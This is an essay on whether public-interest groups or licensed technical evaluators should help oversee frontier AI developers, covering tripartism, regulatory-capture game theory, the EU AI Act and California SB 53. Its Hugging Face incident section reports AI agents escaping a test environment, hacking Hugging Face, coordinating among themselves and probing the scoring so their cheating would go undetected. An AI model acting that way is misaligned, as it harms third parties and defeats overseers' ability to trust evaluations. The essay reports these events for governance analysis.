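# Public-interest groups in the oversight of frontier AI, and who pays for them

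## Who oversees frontier AI and where outside groups come in

Public-interest groups are non-governmental bodies that advocate for the interest a law is meant to protect. Consumer associations and trade unions have long done this in older industries, and a few nonprofits now do it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. People have long disagreed about how much power such groups should have. In 1991 and 1992, the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that the groups have access to the same information as the regulator, sit in on its negotiations with firms, and be able to enforce the law themselves. They called this tripartism because it adds a third party to the regulator and the firm. Some critics would rather rely on independent technical experts, and others object to private groups holding public powers at all. In AI,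 the groups are also small, the companies are very rich, and someone has to pay for the groups' work.

### Developers, authorities and outside groups

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA archive's copy of California's main AI safety statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, and few companies meet both tests.

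Public authorities write the rules and apply them. In the European Union the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. In California the Attorney General can sue, and the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, collects reports of incidents. The European office is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in its evaluation unit in the week before its powers took effect. The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

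Outside groups are neither developers nor authorities, and they do quite different kinds of work.

Advocacy groups try to change the law. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists the groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's source, the term for organizations that bring a bill to a legislator. So at least one of the two laws that matter most here began partly with outside groups.

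Watchdogs check whether developers follow the law and keep their published promises. They compare companies' documents with what the companies did, and complain to an authority or the press when the two don't match. They don't need anyone's permission, but they work mostly from public material, which limits what they can catch. An organization can be both a watchdog and an advocacy group.

Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Much of this work requires access that only the developer can give, and evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to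 keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

Another kind of outside group is the membership organization, chiefly unions and consumer associations. SB 53 gives people from these groups formal seats on one body, a 14-member consortium that is to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute but has no role in supervising developers. Three seats go to labor organizations and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest advocates. Consortium members receive expenses but no pay.

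Of these groups, unions have the best claim to speak for a public, though a limited one, because their members can vote the leaders out or leave. Those members may care a great deal about their jobs and much less about a model escaping its developer's control. A consumer association with a real membership has a similar claim, though subscribers who joined for product reviews have hardly given it a mandate on AI. Advocacy groups and watchdogs that run on donations can speak for an interest, such as safety from catastrophic accidents, but they have to persuade everyone else that the public shares it. Polls sometimes help them. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that Jefferson Public Radio cites, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. Such support for a position doesn't give any particular group the authority to represent anyone. Evaluators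 don't need to speak for a public, since their standing rests on competence.

A further problem is that people who work on AI policy disagree about what the public interest is. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews which goals of AI regulation would serve the public, and collected 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

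### Why capture is a worry in AI

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator favors the interests of the firm it regulates at the expense of the public the law protects. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company's engineers for facts, hope to work there one day, or come to see problems as the company does. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and shape it to their benefit. Ayres and Braithwaite later modeled capture formally.

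Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence producing policy that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials write without industry influence isn't capture, and neither is a good rule that a company persuades them to adopt. The distinction matters in AI because regulators need the firms' help. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A sensible new regulator would be expected to do this, but the early stages of capture would look the same, and an outsider who cannot hear the dialogue has little way to tell which it is.

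*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, traces the added danger in technology industries to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between firms and regulators. All three are extreme in frontier AI. Models change faster than rules do, so officials must keep going back to developers to learn what the rules should cover. Developers hold the training records, internal test results and logs of what their models did, so an official who doubts a claim about an unreleased model must usually ask the company for the means to check it. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Because there are so few developers, each stands to gain enough from a lenient rule to make lobbying worth the cost. The harm from that rule would be spread across millions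 of people, almost none of whom have enough at stake personally to fight it.

There is better evidence that firms try to influence regulators than that they have captured them. In the early 2024 interviews, experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of the information that reaches policymakers (9). Yet most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Most feared weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic account of capture, established firms welcome heavy rules that keep rivals out.

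In the more recent and more pessimistic *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances, which they found by going through 100 news articles by hand. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles came from the periods around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when one would expect the most lobbying and the most coverage of it. The count is good evidence that the tactics are common and varied, but it doesn't show how often they worked, and Birhane and colleagues state that they don't try to measure the extent of capture.

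### The two laws

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every developer of a general-purpose model on the European market. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires their developers to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, to secure the models against theft, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI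 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the text of the Act in AGORA. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

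California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but sets no safety standard of its own. "Catastrophic" means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company can change its framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined, to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count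 without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenues above $500 million, so much of the law's force has to come from publicity and from outsiders' ability to check whether companies do what they published.

### The Hugging Face incident

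In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (since released) and a more capable internal prototype, were running as agents, taking long series of actions on their own. They got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

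OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI toward its own agents, and on 21 July the company named itself as the source.

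OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and limited the work to the events of 7 to 13 July. They published their 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents could already produce passing answers by illegitimate means, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that their cheating would go unnoticed. This finding is more troubling, and the outside groups could reach it only because OpenAI gave them access, within dates it chose.

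Public authorities knew less. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission has sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which reported similar events during its own tests. California has sued OpenAI (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and legislators in Sacramento and Washington have taken up bills on outside testing.

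No public-interest group had a right to take part in any of this. METR and Redwood took part by invitation, and a union or consumer association that wanted to know what had happened had to wait for the companies to publish. Whether such groups can act as a counterweight to the developers depends first on whether they see incident reports and test results or only what a company decides to release. It also depends on which negotiations they can join, since authorities and developers settle much between themselves before any rule or penalty becomes public. Finally, it depends on what a group can enforce on its own when a developer breaks the law and the authority does nothing.

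## The case for giving public-interest groups the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite made the case for tripartism first in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Both versions are theoretical, and Ayres and Braithwaite said they had no practical proposal ready to implement. Their argument starts from a problem that even honest and capable regulators have.

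### How cooperation invites capture

A regulator gets more done when it can trust a firm. The firm looks for the cheapest way to reduce the harm, while the regulator overlooks technical breaches and saves its inspectors for worse offenders. But trust takes time to build. Both sides have to expect to deal with each other again, so that each has something to lose by cheating, and officials need enough discretion to depart from the rules when a firm has a better idea.

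The same conditions also favor capture. In the 1980s Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms instead of prosecuting them if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies, and employed many inspectors from the industry. This could be because cooperation had matured or because officials had become too lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the problem to police corruption. A bribe is worth more to both sides when they expect to deal with each other again, so corruption is more common in squads that deal with the same offenders for years, such as those policing gambling and prostitution, than among detectives who investigate burglaries or murders.

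The usual defenses against regulatory capture are rotating staff, having one agency oversee several industries, and writing narrow rules that leave officials little discretion. These make capture harder but also hinder cooperation between regulators and companies. An inspector who will move on in a year has little reason to build a working relationship, and an official who must follow a rulebook can't accept a cheaper and safer solution that the rulebook doesn't mention.

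Frontier AI has most of the features that were associated with cooperation between regulators and companies in Australia. The EU's AI Office deals repeatedly with a small number of leading developers in one industry, and the people best qualified to assess their models are likely to have worked for such companies or to be considering it. Rotating staff would be hard in an evaluation unit of 36 people, and narrow rules would soon be out of date. The office can hardly avoid dealing closely and flexibly with developers, so any protection against capture has to work alongside that relationship.

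### The three rights

The solution that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed was to leave the regulator its discretion and add a third party with the power to object to how officials use it. They define tripartism as a policy that gives a public-interest group:

- access, for the group and all its members, to all the information available to the regulator;
- a seat at the negotiating table with the firm and the regulator when they make deals;
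- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute.

They thought this was easiest to picture in workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the government inspector around the site, as the company's safety officer does, ask questions at the closing meeting, and receive the report and any later correspondence. If the inspector saw a dangerous machine and did nothing, the representative could take the enforcement action the inspector should have taken. Most Australian states had recently passed reforms roughly like this.

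The rights depend on each other. A group that can't see the regulator's information can't tell a sensible compromise from a sellout, and a group that can't sue is easy to ignore in negotiations. Ayres and Braithwaite expected lawsuits to be rare, since negotiating a deal costs less and gives a group more influence than trying to overturn one afterward. The other parties would still negotiate knowing that the group could sue. That threat would also help regulators who want to be strict without ruining a good relationship, because they could point out that the group would act if they did not.

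Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism for implementing laws and regulations that are already settled. They thought extending it to rulemaking might have merit, but that more than one group should then take part. AI advocacy groups spend much of their effort pressing for new laws, which falls outside the proposal. Tripartism would cover how laws are implemented once they pass, such as the AI Office's exchanges with OpenAI after an incident, or California's decision on whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

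In the simplest version, the state or a council of groups picks one group for each area of regulation, and that group elects its negotiator. The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted one able to "contest" the public interest in a particular statute, and expected it to be a private interest group more often than not. A union would do for workplace safety. For laws on the quality of cars, the best choice might be the trade association of car rental companies, which buy a lot of cars and know what goes wrong with them. By the same reasoning, an association of companies that host other people's models and data might suit AI security, since Hugging Face, one such company, had more reason than most charities to want OpenAI's agents contained.

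Choosing one group shuts out others, which the paper admits raises a problem of legitimacy. Its notes mention two ways of letting voters decide. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would recognize, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group. The state would pay out the money and might give the seat to the group that collected the most.

### Capture as a game

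Ayres and Braithwaite extended a model by the political scientist John Scholz to show why a third party would help. In the model, a firm either complies with the purpose of a law or cheats. The regulator either cooperates, by being flexible about details, or enforces every rule strictly.

Scholz used sulfur pollution as his example. If both sides cooperate, the firm finds a clever way to remove 100 tons a year for $2 million. If the firm cheats a flexible regulator, it removes 50 tons and pays $1 million. A regulator can take advantage of a cooperative firm by letting it install its own solution and then demanding the legally required equipment too. That removes 125 tons but costs the firm $4 million. If neither cooperates, the firm follows the letter of the rules, removes 75 tons and pays $3 million.

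Each side therefore has four possible payoffs. T is the temptation payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment when neither cooperates, and S the "sucker" payoff for the side that gets exploited. The order is T > R > P > S. The model also assumes that 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation gives the highest total. Here is an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

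| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 3, regulator 3 | Firm 0, regulator 5 |
| Firm cheats | Firm 5, regulator 0 | Firm 1, regulator 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Repetition can fix this. If each side plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, cheating leads to punishment in the next round. With these numbers, that threat works only if the players value the next round more than two-thirds as much as the present one.

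The regulator's payoff in this game reflects only the interest that the law protects. The firm's profits don't come into it. Capture means that the regulator begins to care about them, so that it maximizes

αV(firm) + (1 − α)V(agency),

where V(firm) and V(agency) are the two original payoffs and α measures the degree of capture. At α = 0 the regulator cares only about its mission, and at α = 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants.

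Suppose the firm is cheating. If the regulator lets it, the firm gets T and the regulator's mission gets S, which a captured regulator values at αT + (1 − α)S. If it enforces the law, both get P. It will therefore tolerate cheating when αT + (1 − α)S > P, or

α > (P − S)/(T − S).

Now suppose the firm is complying. Strict enforcement is worth αS + (1 − α)T to the captured regulator, and cooperation is worth R. It will stop harassing the compliant firm when R is larger, or

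α > (T − R)/(T − S).

In the example, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4, so a regulator that gives the firm's profits a weight of 0.3 will not punish a firm that cheats, but would still gain in a single round by putting pressure on an honest one.

### Three kinds of capture

Ayres and Braithwaite use these thresholds to separate three things that people usually lump together as capture.

In inefficient capture, a firm and its regulator have been cooperating, but the firm starts to cheat and the regulator no longer cares enough to respond. In the example, the firm's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the regulator's falls from 3 to 0, so the total drops from 6 to 5. The authors expected this to be the most common problem, since most agencies already cooperate far more than they punish.

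Zero-sum capture starts from mutual hostility. The regulator gives up enforcing against a firm that goes on cheating, so the firm gains and the public loses. Despite the name, the gains and losses need not cancel out, and in the example the total rises from 2 to 5. The authors thought that in cases like pollution the public would usually lose more than the firm gained, but Scholz's figures don't establish this. The firm saves $2 million and the public gets 25 more tons of sulfur, so the change is wasteful only if a ton does more than $80,000 of harm. The fairness objection is stronger, because cheats gain an advantage over honest competitors at the expense of people who did nothing wrong.

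Efficient capture also starts from hostility but leads to cooperation. The regulator realizes that making extra demands of a compliant firm does damage, and stops. The payoffs to the regulator and the firm both rise from 1 to 3. Most people would call this being reasonable, and the authors wanted to preserve efficient capture.

Efficient capture is impossible with the numbers in the example, though. The regulator starts tolerating cheats when α reaches 0.2, but doesn't leave honest firms alone until it reaches 0.4, and a firm that can cheat freely has no reason to comply. Efficient capture needs the thresholds to come in the other order, which happens when P − S is larger than T − R. If R were 4 and P were 2, for instance, a regulator with α between 0.2 and 0.4 would leave honest firms alone and still punish cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that professional culture could widen this range,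 if officials looked down on colleagues who bullied honest firms and on those who went easy on dishonest ones.

The example gives both sides the same stakes, which is unrealistic for AI. A note in *Tripartism* gives a version with unequal stakes, in which the regulator tolerates cheating when α times the firm's gain exceeds (1 − α) times the harm to the public. With a gain of 4 and a harm of 1, the threshold for α is again 0.2, but if the harm is 36, it rises to 0.9. Officials who believed that a breach could kill thousands of people would have to be almost entirely on the company's side to tolerate it. A more likely failure in frontier AI is that officials accept the company's word that the danger is small. The model excludes this possibility because everyone in it knows the payoffs, but the risk of such a mistake is a good reason to let someone else look at the same evidence.

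### How extra groups raise the price of capture

Under tripartism, any group with standing can enforce the law on its own, so a firm that wants to cheat safely has to capture the regulator and every group. Suppose capturing each body reduces the firm's payoff by 1.5. Cheating raises its payoff by T − R = 2 if it was cooperating before, and by T − P = 4 if it was not.

| Groups with standing | Cost of capturing everyone | Worth leaving mutual cooperation (gain 2)? | Worth leaving mutual defection (gain 4)? |
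|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| One | 3 | No | Yes |
| Two | 4.5 | No | No |

Each group adds to the cost of capture without increasing the gain, so with enough groups a rational firm gives up. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the real effect would be stronger, because some activists can't be bought at any price. Their example was the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom no sensible company would try to bribe. If even one group included such a person, everything the firm had spent on the others would be wasted.

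The result assumes that the firm must capture each group separately. If two groups rely on the same funder, the firm may need to win over only the funder, in which case the second group adds little protection. The table also compares one payment with one round of cheating. If a single payment bought three rounds, the gain from leaving mutual cooperation would be 6, and deterring the firm would take four groups instead of one. This matters for AI because developers could gain a great deal, for a long time, from a lenient regulator.

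Capture does not always involve spending. The paper acknowledges that officials may also share a company's outlook or go easy on it to avoid conflict. It argues that involving a watchful group removes the second motive, because leniency toward the firm would then start a fight with the group. A shared outlook is harder to deal with, since the group's own people may share it too.

### What stops the groups from being captured

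Adding a guardian raises the question of who guards it, and adding a second guardian raises the same question again. Ayres and Braithwaite answered with contestability, an idea they took from economics. A market with only a few sellers can still have low prices if the sellers fear that a newcomer would undercut them. Similarly, a public-interest group that has sold out should fear that its members will vote out its leaders, that a rival will take its seat, or that disappointed members will leave and start a new group. If that threat were perfect, the firm would have to keep bribing newcomers forever.

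For this to work, members of many groups must have free access to information about regulatory deals, and at least a few people must be ready to challenge the incumbents. Most workers, for example, will never read an inspection report on the notice board, but a few will, and they will complain if they don't like it. Braithwaite had seen something similar when he ran the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s. The federation could sit on only about 50 committees that set product standards. For many others, it turned down the seat "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it could still turn up.

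Contestability is rare even in the markets economists invented the concept to describe. Some economists had thought that American airline routes were contestable, but Ayres had himself published evidence against this. The authors replied that the scarcity of contestable markets is not evidence about what is possible in politics. That is fair, but they also accepted that the theory depends on low barriers to entry. A new group trying to replace an AI watchdog would need people who can find the mistakes in a model evaluation, and few people can do that.

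### Zealous groups

Ayres and Braithwaite's main worry about their proposal was a group that attacks firms whether they comply or not. Any single group can end cooperation by going to court, so each new one makes bad capture harder but also adds another body that could ruin a good relationship. In the example, a group that gives the firm's interests a weight below 0.4 gains in any single round by going after a compliant firm. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw other motives for conflict. Activists may enjoy being "a knight on a white charger", union leaders can win votes with a glorious defeat, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory.

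Some evidence supported the worry. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where labor was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite gave this little weight, for two good reasons. Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints that workers filed, which is very different from taking part in negotiations, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

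They answered that zealotry comes largely from exclusion. A group that is rarely let in treats each chance to enforce the law as its last, and takes everything it can. Leaders with no practical gains to show their members offer symbolic victories instead. If the group has a permanent role and its achievements are published, members will start to judge their leaders by results.

Suppose a group can't tell whether a firm is complying and puts the probability that it is at p. The group's expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)S from restraint and pT + (1 − p)P from confrontation. Because T > R and P > S, confrontation is better whatever p is. With the numbers above, a group that is 90% sure the firm is complying expects 4.6 from confrontation and 2.7 from restraint.

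This argument proves less than it seems to, because in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, confrontation is the better choice even for a fully informed group. Information helps only when the game repeats and a group that knows what the firm did can reward compliance and punish cheating. A group that has to guess will sometimes punish a firm that complied and sometimes spare one that cheated, and both mistakes weaken the firm's incentive to comply. So the group needs both good information and a reason to expect further rounds, which a permanent seat provides.

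Ayres and Braithwaite added that a zealot would still have to convince a judge, against evidence from both the firm and the regulator. They also expected people who negotiate with each other for years to start caring about their reputations. But their examples of powerful groups that behave responsibly were the Australian and Swedish trade union confederations, and their evidence on the Australian one came partly from the four years one of them had spent watching its leaders on a government advisory council. Union members lose wages or jobs when a deal collapses, while donors to an AI watchdog lose much less, so the watchdog's leaders may feel less pressure to compromise. Still, the field research Ayres and Braithwaite knew of suggested that weak or apathetic groups were a more common problem than zealous ones.

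### The bargaining argument

The paper's second argument doesn't depend on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a law requires a protection level of 100. An honest regulator asks for 100, the firm asks for 80, and they settle halfway, at 90, so the public gets less protection than the legislature voted for. If a public-interest group joins the negotiation and asks for 120, and all three parties have equal weight, the average is 100, the level the law requires.

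A more extreme group could push the settlement past the legal standard. Ayres and Braithwaite say the outcome would be worse than before only if the group started more than twice as far above the standard as the firm started below it. This holds if the settlement lies midway between the firm and the group. With the firm at 80 and the group at 140, they settle at 110, which is as far from the standard as the original 90. If the settlement is the average of all three positions, the group would have to ask for 150 to get the same result, which is 2.5 times as far from the standard as the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite thought either kind of overshoot very unlikely, because groups rarely match industry in power and courts usually make it easier to challenge a regulator for doing too much than for doing too little.

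A weaker group still helps, but less. If the group asking for 120 had half the weight of the others, the settlement would be 96. The group matters more when the regulator is captured. If the regulator had accepted the firm's 80, a group with equal weight would raise the settlement to about 93.

The argument assumes that a legislature has already fixed the 100. California's SB 53 doesn't do this for the safety of frontier models, so the standard in any dispute is largely what the company chose to write in its safety framework. Another chapter of *Responsive Regulation* proposes a similar arrangement, called enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state can enforce them. But the firm must first negotiate those rules with the state, under threat of harsher ones, and the book argues that public-interest groups should take part in such schemes. A group that arrived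 only after a developer had published its framework would have much less to bargain over.

Participation can also benefit firms. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a company that agrees on a pollution plan with the regulator and pays for the equipment. An environmental group then hears of the plan, starts a protest, and forces the regulator to demand a different solution in addition to the first. The company would have been better off if the group had been included from the beginning.

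### What the groups need

Ayres and Braithwaite didn't think legal rights would be enough. They wrote that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has "no power base and no information base". They argued that the state would have to pay for technical consultants and lawyers, because without them the groups could not use their rights when it mattered.

Braithwaite applied the idea to nursing homes as a worst case, because their residents are often too frail or frightened to complain. Elected residents' councils would join the meeting at the end of each inspection, help negotiate the plan for correcting any faults, and be able to take the home to court. The state would fund advocacy groups to supply the lawyers. Residents have little power, but they have information, because they eat the food every day and the inspector visits about once a year.

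The chapter concludes that consumer representatives will probably never have as much influence as industry experts on a technical committee, and suggests that groups can realistically aim to become credible watchdogs. Braithwaite has since made a stronger case for them. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he says that regulatory institutions are bound to end in capture and corruption unless third parties take a vigorous part. His best example is coal mining, where he credits union leadership and inspections by workers with cutting deaths more than a hundredfold during the 20th century. Mining technology also changed greatly over that time, so the unions' share of the improvement is hard to estimate. The unions did meet all the theory's conditions, with large memberships, the ability to strike, and members who were in the tunnels every day.

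Groups that watch AI developers have no such natural advantage. They don't work inside the company, and the closest equivalent to the miners is the developer's own employees. Most outside groups could get both information and power only through the law or someone's money.

### Similar arguments about AI

Several writers on AI have called for some kind of countervailing power, usually without the game theory. The fullest argument is *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, by the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024). They observe that AI companies like to consult the public on their own terms. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research into democratic ways of governing AI. In these exercises the company usually picks the questions and decides what to do with the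 answers. Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge companies' decisions whether or not the companies have asked for its opinion. They call this public contestability. It is a broader idea than Ayres and Braithwaite's contestability, which means that rivals can replace a group that does its job badly.

They set three conditions for it. People must be able to organize, power over AI must be divided among several bodies that check one another, and the public must have sources of information that the companies don't control. The last condition is close to the first right in tripartism. To meet it, they suggest published audits, incident databases that accept reports from the public, and something like freedom-of-information requests to companies.

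Cohen and Suzor's discussion of dividing power draws on Braithwaite's later work, in which many partly independent bodies monitor each other. They cite OpenAI as a warning. Its nonprofit board was supposed to protect the company's public mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not give a persuasive reason, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. The board had the formal power to enforce the mission but very little support, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by lacking a power base.

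Cohen and Suzor also want groups to have a say in making rules, which goes further than tripartism. They argue that access should depend on objective criteria rather than invitations, and that several routes are better than one. Their example is "robodebt", an unlawful Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments. It took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and several official inquiries to expose it. A single group with one seat might have missed it or lost the argument. They also warn that a right to sue achieves little until the law sets limits that a court can apply. This is a serious difficulty for applying tripartism to AI, because tripartism's third right is only as strong as the statute a group can sue under.

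Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, an essay written after the Paris AI summit, come closer to the logic of Ayres and Braithwaite's model. They describe states as caught in a social dilemma, in which most would gain from common rules on AI but each feels pressure to side with its own companies. One way out, they suggest, is to bring in other players. This can work, but only if the new players can change what the others gain or lose. The Third Estate of 1789, their own historical comparison, had little such power. It spoke for at least 97% of the French population but had one vote out of three, so the clergy and nobility could outvote it by voting together. The essay advises groups to agree on common methods, form alliances with regulators, and find lasting funding that keeps them independent.

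Others would give power to citizens directly. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that because AI will affect everyone, lay people should share in decisions about it, through citizens' assemblies for example. One advantage is that nobody has to decide which group speaks for the public. But Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that ordinary people could take an active part in every decision that affects them, because nobody could absorb that much information. An assembly of amateurs seems poorly suited to checking a developer's safety claims month after month, and would probably need a standing organization to do it for them.

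Policy reports tend to agree that groups need resources but say less about what powers they should have. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) concludes that civil society can't do its job without money, information and institutional channels of influence, and that it can't replace accountability by the state. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) asks for guaranteed consultation, access to decision-making forums, and protection from political retaliation. These measures would help groups be heard, but none would let a group take a developer to court when the regulator has decided not to. In the theory, the other two powers depend on this one to be effective.

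The term "tripartism" is hard to find in writing on AI. AI scholars have made more use of another idea from *Responsive Regulation*, the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to harsher penalties if a firm doesn't respond. *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024) bases a framework for AI on a later version, which has one pyramid of sanctions and another of support. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) comes closer to tripartism by recommending "smart regulation", in which third parties such as civil society groups, trading partners and international organizations can act as surrogate regulators when they are better placed than the state. Such a surrogate might press a developer through publicity or by refusing to do business with it. Under tripartism, a public-interest group would also have access to the regulator's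 files and could use them in court.

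## The case for independent technical evaluators instead

Many people who want outside oversight of frontier AI would give the job to independent technical evaluators, usually licensed by the government, instead of advocacy groups. Unions and consumer groups would read what the evaluators published. Supporters of this approach include the nonprofits Fathom and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), the policy analyst Dean Ball, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

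### The argument for experts

AI models are hard to assess, even for specialists. According to METR and Redwood, OpenAI at first misunderstood why its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Test scores can be just as hard to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood's Alex Mallen warns that it is very difficult to make results informative about anything outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem gets worse with systems of many interacting agents, because each extra part makes the results vary more. An advocacy group without such specialists could receive every file the regulator has and still not notice that a test with reassuring results measured the wrong thing.

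Another difficulty is that some of the information must stay secret. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give a group and all its members access to the regulator's information, which is reasonable for a report on a dangerous machine. But an AI developer's files may show how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or how to steal the model, and no sensible regulator would send those to every member of a union. A small evaluator with vetted staff is a much safer recipient.

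Supporters also argue that verifiers can keep up with the technology better than legislators. In a statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) proposes a competitive market of verifiers. The government would set one public standard, license several organizations to judge whether developers meet it, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licenses of those whose work proves inadequate.

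Private technical inspection has worked before. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now also covers cars and medical devices. Boiler inspectors had an easier task, though, because they knew what a sound boiler looked like, and nobody has an equally good description of a safe AI model.

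Outside evaluation has broad support. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement in favor of independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Agreeing on what powers evaluators should have is much harder.

### Ball's bargain and AVERI's levels

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight by private bodies. The government would authorize several of these bodies, and a developer could opt in to oversight by one of them. That body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways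 of checking compliance. Ball, who wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly.

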